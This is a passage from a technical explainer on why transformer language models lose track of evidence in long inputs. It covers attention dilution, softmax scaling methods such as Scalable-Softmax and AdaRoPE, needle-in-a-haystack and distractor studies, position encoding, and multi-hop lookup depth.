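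Other groups had derived or used multipliers that grow with the square root of log N or with (log N)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains the disagreement by counting how many tokens score close to the best one. Let N(t) be the number of tokens, including the best, whose scores are within t of the best score. When scores are multiplied by β, a token at distance t has e^(−βt) times the weight of the best one, so N(t) tokens at that distance stop mattering once β is larger than log N(t) / t. The multiplier a head needs is therefore about the largest value of log N(t) / t over all distances.

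Suppose ten of the novel's tokens score within 0.5 of the best score and all 150,000 score within 6. The close group requires a multiplier of log 10 / 0.5 = 4.6, while the whole novel requires only log 150,000 / 6 = 2.0. Here the few near-ties determine how sharp the softmax has to be, and the remaining tokens hardly matter.

The laws differ because they rest on different assumptions about the competing scores. The last column of the table shows how much the multiplier would grow from a 30-token sentence to the novel.

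| Competing scores | Multiplier grows with | Growth, sentence to novel |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following a bell curve | √(log N) | 1.9 times |
| All equally far below the best | log N | 3.5 times |
| All equally far below, with a gap that shrinks as 1/log N | (log N)² | 12 times |

With bell-curve scores, the best of many draws moves further ahead of the bulk as the text grows, so the multiplier doesn't have to grow as much. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another law for keys that point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, in which the multiplier has to grow as N^(2/(d − 1)). With d = 5 this is the square root of N, and the novel would need a multiplier 71 times that of the sentence, compared with only 1.14 times with d = 128. Bruno and colleagues also attribute the differences between the laws to how the scores are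 arranged.

Hayase and Karakida checked their explanation on two trained models. They ran Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, on longer stretches of books and mathematical papers. It predicted the text best when the multiplier grew as log N raised to a power of 2 to 2.5. A small model they trained from scratch on windows of 1,024 tokens learned a multiplier with a power of 0.35 to 0.46. The powers they calculated from the attention scores alone were 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the small model. The calculation correctly puts the power above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for the small model, but it needs the scores of a finished model, so a designer can't use it to choose a multiplier before training.

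### Sharpening the softmax

Ken Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax builds the log N law into the model. As Nakanishi (2025) defines it in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, it replaces e with the length of the text, so the weight of token i with score z_i is

N^(s·z_i) / Σ_j N^(s·z_j)

This is the same as multiplying every score by s log N before an ordinary softmax, where s is learned separately for each head. If the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1/s, the best score's weight goes to one as the text grows. If the whole spread of scores is smaller than 1/s, the weights flatten out.

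With s = 0.43, a starting value from the paper, the threshold is 2.3. A token with a margin of 5 over equal competitors gets 98% of the weight in the 30-token sentence and nearly all of it in the novel, where plain softmax gives it 0.1%. A token with a margin of 2 is below the threshold, so its weight drops from 39% in the sentence to 16% in the novel, which is still far more than the 0.005% plain softmax gives it.

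Nakanishi found the logarithm by experiment. He trained a model of 162 million parameters on windows of 1,024 tokens, with a separate learnable multiplier for each length. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve plus a constant. Hayase and Karakida repeated this with their small model and no constant, and got the smaller powers reported above.

Nakanishi then trained complete models and gave them a needle test, which asked for a seven-digit number attached to a city's name and hidden in a long irrelevant text. The model with Scalable-Softmax found the number fairly reliably in texts about ten times as long as those in training, but the standard one failed beyond short texts. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best attention heads put almost no weight on the number. Switching it to Scalable-Softmax after training helped only partly. However, a single planted sentence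 with a distinctive form is an easy target, and the model was tiny by current standards.

Using one multiplier for a whole model has another drawback, because heads do different jobs. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens a head effectively attends to as one divided by the sum of its squared attention weights. This gives 1,000 when the weights are uniform over 1,000 tokens, and 1 when all the weight is on one token. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, one head in the first layer attended to a few hundred tokens, and to more as the text grew, while a head near the end of the model stayed at one or two tokens at every length. Sharpening suits a head that looks up a fact, but not one that gathers an overall impression of the text.

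AdaRoPE therefore gives each head its own multiplier for a text of length L:

(1/τ) × [ln(1 + max(L, L₀)/L₀)]^γ

L₀ is a reference length, such as the model's original training window. The head learns τ, which sets the overall sharpness, and γ, which sets how fast the multiplier grows beyond L₀. If γ is zero, the multiplier is the same at every length. The method also lets each head adjust its own position code.

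Wang and colleagues used AdaRoPE to extend Llama-3-8B from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, training only these new parameters on 100 samples from a collection of books. At 64,000 tokens, the model scored 51.9 on the RULER tasks, against 12.8 with YaRN, a common extension method that treats all heads alike. The scaling accounts for only part of this gain. On a smaller model, the full method scored 15.8, against 10.0 without the head-by-head multipliers and 13.1 without the adjusted position codes. When they also trained small additions to Llama's other weights on much more text, YaRN reached 61.6 and AdaRoPE 69.1, so ordinary training closed most of the gap.

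### One document among ten thousand

These experiments show that sharper attention helps, but they don't measure what happens inside a model as the text grows. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* with BlockSearch, a model they built from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Given a series of short documents followed by a question, BlockSearch has to write the four-digit code of the document that answers it.

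Each document carries a random code at its start and end. An earlier method that numbered documents by position did much worse, with recall near zero by 5,000 documents. Tokens in a document attend only to earlier tokens of the same document, which saves computation and lets the model process a collection once for many questions. Only the question and the answer attend to everything. In training, each input had 256 documents, including, for each question, 15 wrong documents that resembled the right one.

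The main test used 400 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches and passages, with 500 to 10,000 documents averaging 95 tokens. The largest collection has about 950,000 tokens, of which the right document is one ten-thousandth. Each question needs only one document and no chain of reasoning, so the test isolates the problem of finding a passage. First-choice recall is the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer is the right code. The table compares BlockSearch with three other systems. The vector search uses the same base model to turn the question and each document into separate vectors, then picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. MSA-4B is about seven times larger, and other researchers trained it on long inputs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had no special training for the task. The last two rows come from measurements inside BlockSearch.

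| Number of documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch, recall (%) | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Vector search, recall (%) | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| MSA-4B, recall (%) | 93.8 | 70.2 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, recall (%) | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |
| Right document's attention weight (%) | 82 | 48 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
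| Right document's share of the layer's output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The measurements come from layer 19, counting from 0, where the model settles on the first digit of its answer. The weights are medians over the six of that layer's sixteen heads that carry the search signal. An attention output is a sum over tokens, so Gollapudi and colleagues could split it exactly into the part from the right document and the part from everything else, and compare the lengths of the two vectors.

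The values from irrelevant documents don't cancel each other out, so they obscure the signal from the right document when its weight is small. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01 and text from the wrong documents replaced it, so the length of the whole output fell by only 36%. The output also became less specific to the question. The median cosine similarity between the outputs for two different questions (1 means they point the same way) rose from 0.47 at 500 documents to 0.90 at 10,000.

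Some heads still ranked the right document first when the model failed to name it. At 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked it first for 33% of questions, while the model named it for only 18.8%. The heads' share also fell, to 8% at 10,000 documents.

The added length alone explains less than half of the drop in attention weight, measured on a logarithmic scale. The right document's weight relative to the rest of the collection fell by a factor of about 2,800. Making the collection 20 times as large would by itself have reduced it by a factor of 20, leaving the right document with almost a fifth of the total weight. The remaining factor of 140 came from a fall in the document's score relative to the others, with its highest score dropping from 25.3 to 13.9. One plausible reason is that earlier layers also return diluted averages, so the query in layer 19 no longer represents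 the question as well. The simple formula assumes a fixed margin D, but here the margin shrank when it needed to grow to offset the added length. The formula therefore understates the problem for a model working far beyond its training length.

Some of the lost recall has nothing to do with attention weights. The vector search compares the question with each document separately, with no softmax across the collection, yet its recall still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% because a larger collection has more documents that resemble the right one. Gemini 3 Flash was never more than four points below it, so Gemini's fall from 95.0% to 16.2% doesn't prove dilution. MSA-4B also avoided the complete collapse, which supports the objection that models can learn suitable scores if they train on long inputs, though training doesn't remove the similar documents.

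A 150,000-token novel is about as long as 1,600 of these documents. BlockSearch, trained on only 256 documents, did exactly as well as the vector search at 1,000 and fell nine points behind at 2,500. Dilution is probably a smaller problem than look-alike passages when searching for one passage in one novel, but it becomes severe in collections several times as long.

### What each repair recovered

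Gollapudi and colleagues tried three changes to BlockSearch. The first adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head with no strong match can return a weaker output. The second is Scalable-Softmax. The third, routing, ranks the documents at layer 16 by the model's attention scores and keeps only the top 256 from layer 17 onward. The next table gives first-choice recall, in percent, on the largest collection from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions each have two right documents, and Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches.

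| Version | MS MARCO (10,000) | HotpotQA (10,000) | Natural Questions (8,607) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch, unchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned constant | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Routing | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Scalable-Softmax and routing | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Vector search | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

The constant did little because it can only weaken an output and can't raise the right document's weight relative to the others. Scalable-Softmax did much more, but still gave the right document only 1.9% of the attention weight at 10,000 documents. The unchanged model gave it nearly the same weight, 1.8%, at 5,000 documents, and had a recall of 18.8%, close to the 16.5% with Scalable-Softmax at 10,000. A model can evidently use a weight of 2% fairly well, but not one of 0.2%.

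Routing cuts the number of competing documents to 256, the number used in training. It kept the right document on the shortlist for 96% of MS MARCO questions, so the model had most of the information it needed at layer 16. The remaining task was to choose among 256 similar documents, and BlockSearch did this about as well as the vector search.

The cause of the failure also depends on the dataset. On HotpotQA, vector search lost about 20 points between 500 and 10,000 documents, while unchanged BlockSearch lost more than 96. Routing recovered nearly all of the difference. So when the right documents are easy to tell apart from the others, a model's failure at great length can come almost entirely from how it handles length. On MS MARCO, most of the failure comes from the documents themselves.

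The repaired model can also beat the vector search on LIMIT, a test built on lists of what people like. Its questions, such as "Who likes Joshua Trees?", are hard for a system with one vector per document. With 10,000 lists, or 1.7 million tokens, BlockSearch with both repairs was right 13.5% of the time and the vector search 2.9%. But the repaired model scored only 50.1% even with 46 lists, and its score was still falling as the collection grew. Gollapudi and colleagues say the repairs extend the model's range but do not solve the problem. They tested two small base models, with one sample of questions per collection. The second model, with 360 million parameters, showed the same collapse at shorter lengths.

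### One average for many facts

Even with the weight in the right places, an attention head returns one average of fixed size. In the "Mara lost her key" example from the first section, the values of "Mara", "lost" and "her" were (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). A head that gives half its weight to "Mara" and half to "lost" returns (2, 2), the same as if all the weight were on "her". The next layer can't tell the two cases apart from this output. Real values have a hundred or more numbers, enough to keep several facts distinguishable, but their size doesn't grow with the length of the book.

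An average also loses the number of items averaged. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 300 mentions of Captain Orr and they all have the same value, the result is the same as for 301 mentions. Sharper weights don't help, because the count depends on all the mentions.

Graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between nodes, can have a related problem called over-squashing. As information travels further, each node's vector has to represent a rapidly growing number of nodes but stays the same size. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) defines over-squashing as this excessive compression, which distorts or destroys some of the information. A transformer is a graph neural network in which every token links to all later tokens.

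The transformer version appears in Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. A model chooses its next word from the final vector of the last token alone, so earlier tokens can affect the choice only through that vector. In each layer, information can stay with a token or move to a later one, so early tokens have many more routes to the end than late ones. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 routes to the last, while the last token has only one route to itself.

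Barbero and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two different texts can produce final vectors that get arbitrarily close as the texts grow. Computers store the numbers in these vectors with limited precision, so at some length the vectors become identical and the model has to give both texts the same answer. Their example is a long run of 1s, with or without a 0 at the end. Google's Gemini 1.5 (2024) began to say that the last digit was 1 when it was 0 once the sequence was only about 300 digits long. It did much better when the 0 came first, as expected from the count of routes. When Barbero and colleagues asked it to count the 1s in a long run, it very often answered 100.

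These results come from a model several generations old, tested on sequences unlike any book. Mixing 0s and 1s made the copying task easier, and so did a hint that the answer might not be a 1. A hint adds no capacity, so a better query must have let the model obtain at least some of the missing information. The work shows how the loss happens but gives little indication of how often it affects prose. For a reader of novels, the most relevant finding may be that the loss is worst at the end of the input, where the question usually is. In BlockSearch, too, the outputs for different questions grew more alike as the text got longer.

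Several features of a full-sized model reduce this problem. The final vector only has to hold what the next word depends on, not the whole book. Each new token can also use the cache to attend to the book again with a different query. And every token gets many averages (5,120 in Llama 1 65B), so one head could collect the clue about the lodger in room 7 and another the clue about Captain Orr's brother, without blending the two in a single average.

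However, the number of heads overstates this capacity. In the BlockSearch layer, six of the sixteen heads carried the search signal, and another six put most of their weight on fixed positions regardless of the question. The outputs of all the heads in a layer also end up in the same vector, which in Llama 1 65B has 8,192 numbers. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more room, since each written token has its own vector and its own set of averages. That is probably part of why DeepSeek's V4-Flash answered so many more questions correctly after a long chain of reasoning, though written steps also let a model use one finding to decide what to look for next.

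## Why a passage is missed: wording, look-alikes and position

A passage gets a large share of the attention weight only if it outscores the rest of the text by a wide margin. That margin depends on the question's wording, because attention matches repeated words more easily than related meanings. It shrinks when other passages resemble the right one, and it can also depend on the passage's distance from the question.

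### How attention finds repeated words

A passage is easiest to find when the question repeats its words. Liu (2026) tests this case in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with "The secret code of the river is", which the model must complete.

Attention heads in two different layers can together find an earlier place where the same words occurred and repeat what came next. Heads in the earlier layer copy information about each token into the vectors of the tokens that follow, so the vector of "4821" records that it came after "river is". The head in the later layer, called an induction head, has a query that represents the last words of the input, again "river is". This query matches the key of "4821" because that token followed the same words before, and the value the head returns makes "4821" the likely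 next word.

Researchers use the term "retrieval heads" for attention heads that copy relevant information out of long inputs. Only a small minority of a model's heads do this, according to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026).

### When the passage uses other words

In the *Ghostbusters II* question "How is Oscar related to Dana?", these heads can match little besides two names that occur throughout the script. To find the line in which Frank compliments "Ms. Barrett" on her kid, the model has to connect "related" with "kid" and "Dana" with "Ms. Barrett".

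This is harder when the question comes after the script, because no token in the script can attend to the question. The model computes the key of "kid" before it has processed any of the question. That key may already contain the information that the kid is Ms. Barrett's. The model then has to turn "How is Oscar related to Dana?" into a query close enough to match it. A question that repeats the script's words needs little processing to match, but here the earlier layers have to add the right associations to both the script and the question before a later head can match them.

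NoLiMa, a needle test from February 2025, measures this difficulty by removing most of the words shared by the needle and the question. One needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum, which is in Helsinki, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models in the original test, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on long ones. However, as Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out, 72.4% of NoLiMa's needle-question pairs also require outside knowledge, such as the museum's location. A wrong answer may therefore come from a failed search, missing knowledge or a failed inference.

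Newer models do much better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, put NoLiMa needles into texts of up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens. A typical novel has about 600,000 characters. One needle is a statement that Stuart has been vegan for years. The easier question is who cannot eat fish-based meals, and the harder one is who cannot eat brandade, a dish that contains fish. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16, across several needles and positions, when the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

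| Model and question type | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, easier | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5, harder | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, easier | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harder | 11 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1, easier | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1, harder | 16 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, easier | 16 | 16 | 12 | too long |
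| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harder | 14 | 13 | 11 | too long |

GPT-5's accuracy hardly fell as the text grew. Gemini 3 Flash got several of the harder questions wrong, but it did so even at 10,000 characters, so the mistakes probably came from the inference rather than the search. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got worse with length. GLM-5.2 went from 10 correct answers on the harder questions at 10,000 characters to 4 at a million. With only 16 cases per cell, differences of a few answers mean little. For example, Sonnet 4.5 got 6 of the harder questions right at 500,000 characters and 11 at 600,000.

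Writing out some reasoning first helps a model find evidence worded differently from the question. Banerjee and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for an answer and the line numbers of the evidence with one that asked for brief reasoning and an answer. Averaged over the models, the reasoning prompt scored 27.2 points higher on the harder questions and 8.5 points higher on the easier ones. Some of this gain may come from dropping the line numbers, since adding reasoning while keeping them gained only 12.3 and 2.2 points. Reasoning plausibly accounts for the rest because a model that has written "brandade contains fish" can then search for a character who avoids fish.

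The difference in wording also affects vector search. Banerjee and colleagues used vector search to rank the lines of each text by similarity to the question. In the million-character texts, which had about 5,730 lines, the search had to return 96 lines to be sure of including the evidence for the easier questions and 890 for the harder ones. Hundreds of lines could therefore resemble the question more than the right one did.

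### Passages that resemble the answer

Chroma, which published *Context Rot*, sells a search database, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. Its study is still one of the more carefully controlled. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on texts made of either Paul Graham's essays or research papers. The researchers found the most common themes in each collection and wrote needles on those themes. For the essays, the question was what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. The researchers also checked that the texts contained no other answer.

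For each question, Chroma wrote eight needles that resembled it to different degrees, and measured the resemblance with five embedding models, which turn text into vectors. It then tested language models on each pair of question and needle at eight text lengths and eleven needle positions. The better language models found even the least similar needles in short texts. As the texts grew, accuracy fell faster for needles less similar to the question. The question and the needle were the same at every length, so the added text must have caused the decline.

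Chroma also added distractors, passages that resemble the evidence but don't answer the question. One gave a college professor's best advice, another the classmate's worst advice, and a third the best advice from a high school classmate. The fourth gave advice from the classmate that the writer no longer considered the best. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

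All 18 models Chroma tested did better at finding a planted sentence, or needle, when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled. Chroma had expected the needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, where it interrupts the argument, and offers no firm explanation for the result. If the result holds for fiction, needle tests built from scrambled text overestimate how well models search a novel, although a real clue, unlike a planted sentence, also belongs to its story.

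The study's conclusion that length itself harms performance is less secure, because longer essays also contain more sentences that slightly resemble the needle. Liu tried to separate the two effects by running the river test on five small open models, filling the same positions with either neutral text, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence, or more sentences about secret codes. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 100% of the time with neutral text, but only 11% to 21% of the time with sentences about other codes.

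This contrast overstates the harm from look-alikes. Liu drew the nouns from a list of 51, so some of the added sentences gave the river a second code, about 50 of them in a text of 32,000 tokens. Nothing in the text marks one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, sentences of the same form did little harm unless they gave the river a rival code. Without a rival code, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time, even though the text contained codes for many other nouns. With at least one, they were right 25% to 52% of the time. Novels do contain conflicts like this, for instance when a character lives in one town in chapter 2 and another in chapter 20, but readers can usually tell from the story which is current.

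Liu also measured how much attention reached the evidence, using the eight heads in each model that gave the river sentence the most weight when the input contained nothing else. Their average weight on it ranged from 51% to 77% across models, and fell to between 17% and 31% when the sentence was among others about different codes. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the losses were near zero until the weight dropped to about 35%, then rose steeply. These results fit the account of thinning attention weights, but they don't prove that the weights cause the errors, because Liu observed them without changing them.

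Other experiments also suggest that unrelated text does little harm by itself. Banerjee and colleagues filled inputs with up to a million characters of short, unrelated facts and asked questions that each needed two planted facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added noise to each item the model had to process, which more than doubled the length of the inputs. Success rates barely changed when the number of items stayed the same.

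Other studies using more realistic material also found the decline that Chroma reported. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 points of accuracy at the greater length, Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3, and one model lost nothing. Many models also made up more answers about things that weren't in the documents. In *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2026) used filler that resembled the evidence, because a model can spot a passage that differs from the surrounding text without understanding the question. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning, its average score over seven languages fell from 59.8% with no filler to 25.3% at 128,000 tokens. Some of those tasks required counting or combining facts, so failing to find passages doesn't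 explain the whole decline.

Copying tests are a closer parallel. Chroma asked models to reproduce a long run of a single word, such as "apple", with one "apples" somewhere in it, and every model made more errors as the run grew. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), accuracy also fell with length for every model tested, and the models did especially badly on strings with many repeated parts. An induction head would have trouble with such strings because the last few tokens match many earlier places, which may continue differently.

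### Is the middle still lost?

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 found facts at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than facts in the middle. The graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped, and the effect became known as "lost in the middle".

For plain questions about a single fact, the effect of position has largely disappeared in strong models. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented exchanges at even intervals into a transcript of the sitcom *Friends*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions correctly at each of seven lengths, the longest filling 92% of its million-token window. McKinnon works at Google, and the test had no competing facts or paraphrased questions. But Chroma also found no notable difference between its eleven needle positions, and *Boosting Instruction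 Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list and whether models followed it.

Harder tasks still show some effect of position. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) gave models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative one. At all four model sizes, the negative review affected the answer less when it was in the middle of the list than when it was at either end. Position therefore mattered even with only ten short reviews. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the models sometimes had to accept a planted statement that contradicts common knowledge, such as that black coffee contains milk. The extra errors were most common when that statement was a third or two thirds of the way through the text.

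Even so, leaving out the middle of a book is risky. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.0 when given only 16,000 tokens from the beginning and end of each document, and 24.2 when its input could include 128,000 tokens. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) also points out that shortening an input can remove text that is hard to use but contains the answer.

### How a model represents distance

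One possible cause of position effects is the code that represents word order. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys instead of adding a position code to each token's vector. It splits a query or key of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in its own plane. For a token at position p, the arrow in plane m turns by an angle of p × ω_m, where

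ω_m = θ^(−2m/d)

The constant θ is usually between 10,000 and 100 million. Plane 0, the first, turns fastest, at one radian per token, or a full turn about every six tokens.

Both arrows turn, so the score depends only on the difference between the two positions. If the tokens are Δ positions apart, the score before the usual scaling is

Σ_m [a_m cos(ω_m Δ) + b_m sin(ω_m Δ)]

Here a_m and b_m depend on the contents of the query and the key, and a_m is their ordinary dot product in plane m. In the fastest plane, a distance of 3 tokens nearly reverses the contribution of a_m, because cos 3 is −0.99, and a distance of 6 nearly restores it. With d = 128 and θ = 10 million, the slowest plane needs about 49 million tokens for a full turn, so it hardly turns over the length of a novel. The fast planes distinguish neighboring words, and the slow ones distinguish parts of the book.

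Once a plane has made a full turn, its angle no longer identifies a single distance. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, with the settings above, 53 of the 64 planes are still within their first turn at 100 tokens, but only 30 at 32,000. By the same formula, about 23 are at 150,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the trouble with distant passages. It probably makes them harder to find but not impossible, because training could teach a head to search mainly with its slow planes.

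Distances longer than any in training cause a different problem. Suppose a model has trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, and one of its planes makes a full turn every 50,000 tokens. During training, that plane never turns more than 59 degrees. Across a novel it makes three full turns, so the model computes scores at angles it wasn't trained on. These scores may be too high for irrelevant text or too low for the evidence.

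Position extension reduces this problem by changing the angles. The simplest method, Position Interpolation, multiplies every position by the old length divided by the new one. Position 150,000 becomes 8,192, so every distance in the novel falls within the trained range. But neighboring tokens are then only 0.055 of a step apart, which makes their order harder to distinguish in the fast planes. YaRN therefore leaves the fast planes mostly unchanged and compresses the slow ones, and LongRoPE searches for a separate factor for each plane. These methods let a model represent longer distances, but it may still need training on long texts to use them well.

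Unfamiliar positions can lower accuracy even without competing text. Du and colleagues (2025) masked filler so that models couldn't attend to it, but kept its positions so that the other tokens stayed just as far apart. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone is harmful. Liu repeated the experiment with a control that left the filler visible. On the river test at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 48% to 54% of the time with the filler masked and 96% to 99% with it visible. The model had probably never encountered a long run of positions without any tokens. The masking experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary long texts, which have no such gaps.

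On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's score only slightly, from 59.1% to 57.5%. The same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to help models by bringing relevant text closer to the question. The model first processes the input normally, and a few of its attention heads rank the sentences by how well they match the question. On a second run, irrelevant text between the evidence and the question takes up fewer positions in the fast planes. No words are removed, and the slow planes keep the original order. The next table gives accuracy on NoLiMa, averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, all within the models' normal windows. STRING is an earlier method that changes positions without using the question.

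| Model | Unchanged (%) | STRING (%) | Zhang and colleagues' method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 33.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 22.9 | 25.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 11.5 | 17.1 | 24.1 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 18.6 | 25.9 | 35.6 |

Because the ranking comes from the models' own attention heads, these gains suggest that small models can often locate evidence better than their answers indicate. Distance may explain the gains, but compressing the irrelevant text also blurs its word order and may weaken distractors. The method helped mostly on tasks that depend on finding passages. It hardly changed the scores on RULER's two question-answering tasks, and in one case the score fell slightly.

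### What ordinary training rewards

Training may also give models too little practice at using distant text, because most of it consists of predicting the next token, and nearby words are often enough for that. After "Dana sets the brakes on the baby", "buggy" is easy to guess without the rest of the script. But if a late chapter of the detective novel names the lodger from room 7 again, predicting "Vale" may require a sentence from the beginning of the book.

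A made-up example shows how weak the training signal for using distant text can be. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on distant text, and using that text raises the model's probability for the right token from 1% to 90%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, for that token, but by only 0.0045 when averaged over all thousand. If the average penalty is about 2, that is an improvement of roughly 0.2%, even though the model has learned something essential for reading novels. Better guesses about nearby words can easily reduce the average penalty by more.

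An average over all tokens is therefore a poor measure of long-range reading. A better measure would compare each token's probability given the whole text with its probability given only the last few thousand tokens. Researchers could then score a model only on the tokens whose probability rises most with the whole text, since those depend on distant text. The training texts also matter. Banerjee and colleagues observe that training collections rarely contain long-range dependencies, and describe work by Zhuang and colleagues (2025) that creates training data with references between distant passages.

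There is more direct evidence that the mix of training tasks affects which positions a model uses. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that training on tasks requiring recall from the whole input made models favor the beginning, while training on tasks focused on recent items made them favor the end. Training on both produced the U shape. The bias was weaker in more complex models, which may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash found the invented lines from *Friends* wherever they were.

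## Chains of clues: how many dependent steps one pass can take

A model can't search for some passages until it has read another one. In the lodger novel, the question leads only to clue C, which leads to clue A and then to clue B.

In each layer, a token's query depends only on the vector the token has when the layer starts. The question therefore can't use what it gets from clue C to look for clue A until the next layer. Extra heads don't help, because all the heads of a layer work at the same time from the same vector. Suppose an early layer has already gathered the words of each clue into one vector. The search then takes three more layers:

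1. The question's query matches "took the case" in clue C and brings back "room 7".
2. The new query matches "room 7" in clue A and brings back "Vale".
3. The next query matches "Vale" in clue B and brings back Captain Orr's brother.

Two layers are enough if the clues combine with one another. In the first layer, the question attends to clue C while the tokens of clue B can attend to clue A, which comes earlier in the book and also contains "Vale". The vector of clue B then includes "room 7". In the second layer, the question attends to clue B by matching "room 7" and retrieves the brother directly.

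But the question comes after the book, so nothing marks room 7 as important when the tokens of clue B attend to clue A. The model has to make such joins for every name and object in the novel, in case a later question needs one. If "Vale" occurs 300 times, attention from clue B also has to select the one mention that gives the room, and the vector at clue B can hold only some of the retrieved information.

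### One lookup after another

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, examined which layers carry out which lookup. They trained 12-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture on facts about 500 invented people, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and on questions with two, three or four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer immediately with a name.

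To trace the lookups, the researchers replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the vector from a question in which one person along the chain was different, then measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Changing the first person mattered most in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people mattered in deeper layers.

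The models learned to answer new combinations of facts almost perfectly, but only with a lot of training. Two-hop questions needed 20,000 training questions, three-hop questions needed 200,000, and four-hop questions needed 2 million. With 20 kinds of relationship, each person has 400 possible two-hop routes and 160,000 four-hop routes. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relationship at each of the first two hops, four hops needed no more training questions than two. Teaching the short chains first also reduced the number needed for four hops from 100 times the two-hop number to five times.

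They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L that a model needs for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per number, d the length of a token's vector and H the number of heads. The question names the relationships before the starting person, so the tokens for the relationships can't contain information about that person. The last few tokens get one vector per head and layer from the relationship tokens, and these vectors have to determine where the chain ends for every possible starting person. Longer chains can connect people in more ways, so they may need more vectors and therefore more layers.

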